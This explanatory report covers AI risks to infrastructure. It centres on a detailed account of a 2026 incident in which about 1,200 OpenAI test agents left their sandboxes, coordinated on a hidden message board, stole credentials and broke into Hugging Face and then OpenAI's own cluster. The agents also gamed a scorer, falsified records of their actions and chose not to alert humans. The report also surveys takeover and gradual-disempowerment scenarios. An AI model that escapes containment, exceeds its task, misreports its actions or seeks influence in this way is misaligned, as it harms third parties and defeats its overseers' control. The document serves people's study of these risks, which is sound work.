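Over six days in November 2026, so many American systems failed that some people suspected a superintelligence was responsible. On 12 November, Microsoft's email and office services went down for almost a day. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. It was the longest such stop since September 2001, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026). JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency's internal network had problems over the following days.

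Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that someone he knew in the technology industry thought "SI", meaning superintelligence, could be responsible for the failures. Around the same time, he said he was 98% certain that they weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary causes, including a newly installed router at the FAA and a software bug at JPMorgan, and that neither officials nor the companies reported any evidence of malicious AI.

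Microsoft's explanation reads like an example from Perrow. A bug introduced in July was already in its gateway servers when the company rerouted some traffic through them while they had less capacity than usual, as UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* describes. The servers became overloaded and stopped responding, until more than 80% of those in the affected gateway were unavailable. The failure also disrupted OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI services by breaking connections that supplied them with data.

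Some experts doubted that so many failures were unrelated. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026) that pure coincidence was statistically improbable and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. But nobody can judge how improbable it was without knowing how often large systems fail in a normal week. People also notice small faults more after big ones, and in a quieter week few would have remarked on the National Weather Service's website being down for an hour.

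There may still have been a common pressure. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed organisations' efforts to patch and upgrade old systems. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI was adding to the strain by finding so many weaknesses so quickly that everyone has to fix them at once. This is plausible in general, although Microsoft and the FAA didn't mention rushed security fixes in their explanations. If Warner is right, AI can make infrastructure less reliable without access to it.

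The official denials didn't convince everyone. A stranded passenger interviewed in CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) said she didn't necessarily believe the government. Such distrust could matter in a real incident, because people who can't tell an attack from a faulty router may respond too late to an attack or overreact to a router failure.

### AI in essential services and the rules for it

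It is unclear how far AI agents already operate in power, water, finance and telecoms. Grid operators have long used machine learning to forecast demand, banks use it to detect fraud, and telephone companies use it to manage traffic. Most of these programs do one narrow job and can't plan. The agents described in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, mostly handle documents, customer enquiries and computer code. The FAA had added AI tools to its systems only a few days before it stopped all flights, though their supplier said the tools didn't cause the failure.

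AI agents that write code can affect infrastructure they have no direct access to. If an agent works on software that thousands of companies install automatically, a mistake or a deliberate flaw could spread the way CrowdStrike's update did. Human review and staged releases are the main defences against this, but both reduce the time companies save by using agents.

Even an AI that only advises a power grid's operators can become hard to switch off if the operators stop making their own forecasts. They can test for this dependence by switching the AI off for a day while nothing is wrong. Dependence that builds up across a whole economy over years is much harder to test for or reverse.

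In December 2025 American and Australian cyber security agencies and their partners published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to make sure the equipment can fail safely without the AI. It also advises them to prefer sending data out to an AI over giving it a permanent connection into the control network. That would remove most of the AI's ability to affect the equipment while preserving much of its usefulness.

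The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in critical digital infrastructure. People must be able to oversee and stop such a system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. A legal right to stop a system is also of little use to an operator who would have to shut down the service to do so.

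Rules for a single operator stop working well once agents deal with other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one organisation runs every agent, it can change or stop any of them. If several organisations share a platform, they have to agree on rules, and each controls only its own agents. On the open internet there may be no authority over the agents, and the remaining protections depend on shared infrastructure, such as reliable ways to identify an agent. The cascade model suggests that this matters because a company can cut its own links but can't lower the average number of links for everyone else.

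### Separating agent economies from the human one

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose partly separating the markets where AI agents trade with one another from the human economy. They call a set of such markets a "sandbox economy". They describe these economies by whether they began deliberately or by accident, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect that, without a change of course, a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident.

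The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a warning about connecting automated systems to infrastructure. Automated trading helped to send American share prices down by about 9% before they largely recovered, all within about half an hour. A five-second pause in trading on one exchange was enough to stop the fall in a key futures contract. The episode shows that briefly disconnecting systems can work, but the pause has to be built in advance, because people could not have decided on it while the crash was happening.

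Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. A crash among agents might then destroy a lot of agent currency without emptying anyone's bank account. In the cascade model, this lowers the chance that a failure crosses from one part of the network to the other. It would also limit reach, since an agent with a fortune in agent currency couldn't spend it directly on computers or factories.

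But a completely sealed economy would be useless, as the proposal acknowledges, because agents have to buy and sell things that people want. Each opening makes the economy more valuable but weakens the barrier. Businesses also have a reason to bypass the barrier, because a company that lets its agents trade directly with the outside world may gain an advantage over competitors that keep theirs inside. No company can keep the economy separate on its own.

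The barrier offers even less protection against dependence on the sandbox. How well it protects people depends partly on how much of the economy moves inside it. If agents came to arrange most of a country's food deliveries in a sandbox, a crash there could leave shops empty even if none of the sandbox's currency had ever reached a human bank.

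## What 1,200 connected agents did at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and did not intend them to communicate with one another or use the internet. About 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which no person had ordered.

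Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

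### From a note to a break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure its models' full ability.

The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents looked for other ways to pass. One of the few things they could reach was an internal service for installing software, and they discovered that they could leave messages for one another there.

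OpenAI's agents had done this before, and OpenAI had several chances to notice. The dates below are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note in the software service asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed both this and the messages |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but they advised that the test could continue |
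| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed testing, and agents regained internet access and started a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them |
| 11 July | Agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers and then ran their own commands on them |
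| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Such tampering could have spread the damage to everyone who downloads them.

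Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a system that uses language models to flag suspicious events. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and eventually recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to a forensic timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

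OpenAI took longer to understand its part in this. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

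### Whether this was one actor or many

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Sol accounted for about a tenth of the message board transcripts, so its agents seem to have been less likely to join the attack, though these figures are rough.

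Agents that ran on the same weights still took separate names and roles. The one that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It posted a request for help, and 53 agents sent 1,188 messages within three hours. The next morning it handed its notes to a newly arrived agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The new agent became the main coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

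The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could claim a piece of work as its "owner", post HOLD to make others wait, or VETO a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. Another agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later thanked it. But these rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when nobody replied.

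An agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time other agents adopted it. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. Nineteen of them posted keys and sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

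Some of these agents accepted losses for the group, as the first section's test for a single actor requires. One, called 53927, volunteered for an experiment that might crash it permanently. It never reported back, and the others warned against repeating the attempt. Another had most of a very large budget left when its peers urged it to end its run so they could learn from the result. It hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

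That last remark weakens the case for a shared goal. Many of the volunteers had already seen their flag by improper means and believed that the scorer would fail them for it. They called this being "poisoned". An agent that expects to fail has little to lose by taking a risk. The agent that first proposed one popular series of risky experiments set up an experiment of its own, but removed it minutes before finishing because it still had a chance of passing. The recruitment of volunteers also weakens the case, since copies that all cared only about the same outcome should not have needed so much persuading. Coordinators assigned recruiters to find volunteers, and some applied pressure. One agent promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours and gave in when another agent told it to keep its promise.

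But the agents were more generous than separate actors with separate aims would usually be. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and few bargained over the terms. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that took from the group without contributing and noticed none.

To count as a single actor, the agents must also be able to coordinate. The message board gave the agents a way to communicate and a memory that outlasted any one of them, and they used it well enough to run a large attack. But they also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

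The 1,200 agents are therefore best counted as many actors with similar habits, whose aims overlapped for a few days. Their aims overlapped most on the afternoon of 11 July, and they came close to being one actor, with most of those on the board working on the attack and a few directing the rest. Hugging Face could see only the attack, so the agents looked to it like a single "autonomous AI agent system".

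### What the connections made possible

The group's clearest advantage was that it could learn from an agent's final act. A lone agent can't find out what happens after it submits its answer, because its run is over. On the board, other agents were still there to receive what it learned, and one agent managed to send back a fragment about how the scorer worked. Agents that ran out of budget could also pass on half-finished research, as PHASEONE10841 did.

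One agent's discovery also became available to hundreds of others. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July found the first serious flaw in the company's systems early the next morning. Another agent repeated the method and posted it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The total of 700 out of 1,200 understates how willing the agents were, because many of the others had stopped running before the attack began or had little time to join it.

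Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall. The agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and some of their projects may have been distractions.

The connections also spread a harmful mistake. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to obtain the flag for any task. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the nonexistent check, and broke into another company in the process. Separate agents might have made the same mistake,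 but they would have had less opportunity to build on it together.

Nobody had planned a connection between OpenAI's test and Hugging Face. The software service could reach the internet because it had to download packages, and many agents shared it because that was convenient. A customer of the cloud company Modal was running a poorly protected application, which the agents took over and used as a base. Hugging Face users had left passwords online. None of these conditions alone would have let an agent get from a sandbox to Hugging Face's servers, and the people responsible for each had little reason to think about the others.

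The software service also connected agents that never ran at the same time. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left there, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the first group would not have prevented this, because the keys and code would still have been on the service.

### What the agents were trying to do

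When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it said the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* likewise described an attempt "to steal the answers". A month later, Wijk and colleagues found instead that most agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer.

They had AI agents examine the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time and record every motive that appeared in their reasoning.

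| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

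About 60 of the 100 were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records, so the early reports were more incomplete than wrong. The two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might read someone else's attempt either to copy the answer or to see how the scorer had judged it. OpenAI's technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but OpenAI acknowledges in its shorter account that many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

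None of the reasons in the table is hostile. The agents harmed Hugging Face because they thought its servers might contain something useful. The 66 that wanted credentials or infrastructure were pursuing instrumental goals, and some had no clear idea how they would use them. The impossible tasks probably made this much more likely. In the experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models also took forbidden shortcuts far more often when the approved route was blocked.

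The agents understood what they were allowed to do. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found none that decided it was part of the test. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another was reluctant to run unauthorised code on a real company's system. It paused until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission.

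A few agents objected more effectively. Some read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. One stopped short of rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers, though it continued with the rest of the attack. Another asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. An agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the veto held, even though the agents were already using stolen access to attack a company.

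A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. In the DeepMind swarm study, however, some agents did try to expose cheating. The earlier argument that informers make large conspiracies fragile depends on some agents trying to inform, which happened in only one of these two cases. OpenAI's agents had no obvious way to contact a human, which partly explains why none tried, but they didn't look for a way either. Some said that reporting wasn't their task, and others posted their concerns on the message board.

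The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contain successful fakes, all apparently small tests. The reasoning Wijk and colleagues saw was about fooling the automated scorer, with only weak signs of agents hiding from people. One example was a malicious change to Hugging Face's code that an agent labelled as routine diagnostics. However, a false record can mislead a human investigator even if it was meant for the scorer.

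### Rogue collective or trained behaviour

Some descriptions of the incident emphasise the agents' independence. OpenAI called it the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and a "warning shot". Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it "the first autonomous agent cyber attack", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

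On a more sceptical reading, the models did what their training had rewarded, and the company's security was lax. Describing the agents as a swarm or a collective can also make a failure sound like an achievement. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

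OpenAI's own findings provide much of the evidence for the sceptical reading. Agents increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings during training runs that contributed to the research model, and some of this behaviour earned rewards. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no setting for that. The agent took control of the whole machine to change the time, and earned a reward for doing so. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to inventing their own communication channels.

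OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but the people in charge of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

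These two readings are compatible. Training can explain why the agents behaved as they did, and they may also have formed a group that pursued aims nobody had given it. Tracing the behaviour to training isn't reassuring, because OpenAI didn't intend to teach it. In most takeover scenarios, the dangerous goals are also an unintended result of how developers built the system.

The sceptics have a stronger point about prevention. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Even that may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. Reducing 700 attackers a hundredfold would leave seven, and it took only one to find the credentials and the first serious flaw. But these agents encouraged one another, so seven might never have started an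 attack.

### How much the investigators could check

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. That period excludes the first message boards in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues also had no mandate to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The public has only OpenAI's account of the role training played.

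OpenAI could remove anything confidential from the investigators' report. It allowed them to quote only 30 extracts of the agents' reasoning word for word, and withheld some information about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say they disclosed in the report any other removals that were important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

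Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

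The investigators picked 100 messages at random and found the agent responsible for 99 of them, so their transcripts probably cover nearly all the agents that used the board. The motives in the table are much less certain, because they come from an AI's interpretation, which nobody had time to check closely.

### How far this was from a takeover

The agents never came close to making important decisions for society. They were trying to pass a test, and most of their plans went no further than that. Hugging Face removed them by revoking their access. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why they stopped, but the attack quickly slowed. Neither account describes an agent copying its own weights to an outside computer, so OpenAI could still shut the models down. A swarm like the one in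 Amodei's forecast would have to survive attempts to revoke its access and shut it down.

The agents got further inside OpenAI. A security alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Over the next five hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, took full control of a machine in one of the company's research clusters and created a new administrator account. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, and its staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. The cluster supported the virtual computers in which OpenAI runs its agents, so access to it could have helped any agents that wanted to avoid being shut down.

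## How people could lose control with no hostile system

OpenAI was able to shut down its agents in July 2026 with little disruption because they were only taking a test. A company whose agents ran its factories, payroll and contract negotiations would find that much harder. In some takeover scenarios, most of society ends up in that company's position without any system breaking in or planning it. In this structural loss of control, people lose influence through competition and dependence.

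### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story about companies that automate themselves. It begins with competing technology firms selling management software that reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff and even settle disputes between them. Companies that do this make decisions faster and others start to fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.

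The automated companies then trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, and together they need nothing from companies outside the network. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management tool. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers have received generous payoffs.

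Regulators can't keep up. Banks run by people are too slow for the network, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records they need to trace transactions. The companies also sell people abundant goods at very low prices, so prosecutors have hardly any case under antitrust law based on harm to consumers. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

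By the time people are sure something is wrong, the factories are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life. The companies keep producing and gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't.

Christiano described a similar point of no return on the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the workers are together strong enough to stop people from reversing the decision.

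No company in Critch's story hates people or sets out to overthrow them. But the story involves force, because someone or something has to defend those factories. In the fast version, the flash economy, armed drones also visit some national leaders to encourage them to give up nuclear weapons.

### Why fixing one company's AI isn't enough

Critch calls the driving force in these stories a "robust agent-agnostic process". A process is robust if it tends to continue when something disturbs one part of it. It is agent-agnostic if it matters little who carries out which step. For example, when a group of friends walks to a restaurant, one may stop to look in a shop window, but the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still reaches the restaurant.

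In the Production Web, people lose control because companies compete to produce more. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, with the same result. In a third version, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow quickly, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Governments then can't shut down the network of companies without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

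Acting against one company achieves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose automated companies make up 10% of the economy and grow by 15% a year, while the rest grows by 5%. After 40 years the automated companies make up 81%. If a government closes a tenth of them at the start, the others still reach 79%, which puts them about 14 months behind. If it instead uses taxes or compulsory checks to cut the growth of all the automated companies to 7% a year, they reach only 19%.

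If aligning one company's AI makes it slower, the effect is much the same as closing the company, because a rival can make the same deal first while the aligned AI waits for its board's approval. But if alignment doesn't reduce speed or profit, the company keeps its place in the market and its rivals can copy its approach. The argument therefore depends on how much speed or profit a company has to give up to keep its AI under control.

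Critch favours both giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the pressure to compete. Changing the whole arrangement can be easier than changing one participant, just as it may be easier to talk a group out of going to a restaurant than to persuade one member to stay behind.

War can work the same way. Critch imagines two countries that each promise to annihilate the other if their monitoring systems detect an attack. A false alarm leads to disaster whether software launches the weapons or officers launch them on the software's advice. Keeping a person in the loop doesn't help much if that person has orders to follow the advice.

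### Christiano's slow and sudden failures

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways to lose control, and only one requires systems that knowingly work against people.

The slow failure starts because trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which ones work. It can't use trial and error in the same way to learn how to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. As AI gets better at pursuing measurable goals, those goals increasingly determine what happens.

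Police forces might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first they may do this by preventing crime, but later it may be easier to hide failures and intimidate anyone who complains. Investors may own increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their AI advisers only convince them that they are succeeding.

For a while, people notice such problems and choose better targets. Eventually society becomes too complex for them to do this alone, so they give the job to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. They really do get richer for a time, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether the new arrangement is worse than corporate lobbying or corrupt government.

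The sudden failure involves systems that seek influence, which training might produce by accident. These systems would score well in training, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Testing whether a system seems nice would then favour those that are best at seeming nice. People would need automated defences to catch systems cleverer than people, but the same kind of training could make the defences seek influence too.

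Influence-seeking systems remain useful until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack leaves society too weak to recover from many failures at once. A few automated systems break down, the disruption puts others in situations they weren't trained for, and more fail. The influence-seeking systems then stop obeying, because they have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards. They don't have to collude, since the crisis gives all of them the same opportunity. If people have been good at fixing small failures, they may never have had a medium-sized one to warn them.

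The sudden failure needs adversarial systems, although even these aren't hostile in the strict sense, since they harm people to gain influence. The slow failure needs no such systems at the start, but it may not stay peaceful. Systems that pursue crude targets can end up manipulating consumers, coercing citizens and obstructing reform, because doing so improves their measured results. The Production Web resembles the slow failure, but its target is even cruder because its companies maximise production rather than people's reported satisfaction.

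The slow decline can also lead to the sudden failure, if influence-seeking systems become established during the decline and a crisis follows. Christiano describes a quieter ending too, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

### Losing influence over the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control permanently "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. Their central claim is that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people. People have influence through voting and consumer choice, but also because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

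The economy is the simplest case. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make those things. If AI does most of the work, people lose their main source of income and with it much of their influence over what companies make. This change could begin before AI can do the work. If students and employers expect AI to take over a skill, they stop learning it or training people in it, and society then depends on AI for that skill.

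People might lose control and still live well. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. People might then be unable to afford food, even if entertainment were almost free.

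Culture has also depended on people, because ideas spread through human minds. An idea that badly harmed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can create ideas and pass them to one another, which weakens this limit on harmful ideas. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these posts became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was small, but the case suggests that a pattern of behaviour can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

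Governments need people to pay taxes, work in offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated weapons under a government's control might not. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less reason to listen to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. The comparison supports their concern, but Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and the country is still democratic, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found oil.

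These institutions may not keep one another in check. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would become dependent on the state just when it stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and then use that influence to grow richer. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI do what its developer intends won't be enough.

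### Collapse after many smaller shocks

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by one superintelligent system, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions from many different AI systems weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

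Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and rumours that spread before the blackout make it harder to restore order. Countries busy with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

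A superintelligence can reach almost every part of society and grows stronger as it does so. In the accumulative case, each AI system affects only some sectors, and the danger comes from their combined effects. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control of the most advanced AI, much like controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share what they find.

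One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered. Connections can also help countries recover, because undamaged places can send aid.

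An accumulative collapse might not be an AI takeover. If power stations and data centres stop working, AI systems may have no more control over the future than people do. Gradual disempowerment fits the definition of a takeover better, because society keeps running but people no longer direct it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list accumulative collapse, gradual disempowerment and takeover by misaligned AI as separate risks. They argue that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. This is right about many of the details. For example, better alignment might prevent a rebellion without preventing job losses. But the three risks aren't completely independent, because rapid AI progress and intense competition would make all of them more likely.

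### General ability spread across a network

Testing each AI system separately may not show what a group of them can do. The DeepMind researchers who proposed sandbox economies address this problem in another paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). Their patchwork hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of more limited agents.

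In one example, four AI agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A coordinates the work, B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the figures, and D writes code to analyse the trends. A then combines the results.

Suppose a job has four steps, and each of four AI agents specializes in a different one. Each agent succeeds 90% of the time at its own step and 10% of the time at each of the others. Working alone, an agent would finish the whole job about once in 1,100 attempts (0.9 × 0.1³). If each agent does its own step and they pass on their work without mistakes, they would finish the job 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A tester who examined the agents one by one would conclude that they could not do the job.

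A developer can test a single very capable system and add safeguards before releasing it, but a network of agents may have no such developer and no release date. Its ability could grow slowly as new agents join, or jump when someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks. The agents might hire people for jobs they can't do, such as physical work, while choosing the goals themselves.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend testing groups of AI agents as well as individual agents. Warning signs would include a group that regularly solves problems none of its members can solve alone, or a stable cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Companies have a reason to build such groups, because several specialized models may cost less than one powerful model.

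The OpenAI incident provides some support for the claim that general ability will appear first in a network, since the agents together probably reached milestones that one agent of similar ability could not have. But the claim has become less convincing. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models managed only software tasks that took people less than three hours. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents working for different people also still coordinate badly.

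Even a network with general ability wouldn't necessarily try to take control. It would need a shared goal, or something like the competition in the Production Web to push it in a direction nobody had chosen. The hypothesis is more useful as a warning about safety tests than as a takeover scenario.

### Why owners would let it happen

When Critch published the Production Web, Christiano objected that if every company's AI served its owners well, the owners seemed to have no reason to let it use up their air and water. An aligned company could automate fully, trade with other automated companies and grow as fast as any of them, and still give its shareholders what they wanted. If food or oxygen began to run out, its AI should work hard to secure them, because its owners would need them. Competition explains why companies produce a lot, but it doesn't explain why people would stop receiving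 the proceeds.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, an automated chief executive might meet the board regularly to check that its decisions were what the board wanted. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but the boards fail to agree to do so.

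Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He said the same of an AI that behaves well only when someone can check, while knowing that its other actions will lead to its owners' deaths. On this view, the Production Web mainly describes a failure to align individual systems, and better alignment would prevent it.

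This disagreement is partly about words, since both sides agree that the AI in the story fails its owners. The practical question is how much effort it would take to keep the AI doing what its owners want. If a few people could check it in a couple of days, competition would be the main reason for skipping the checks. But the main problem would be that nobody knew how to align the AI if checking it took almost as much effort as training it.

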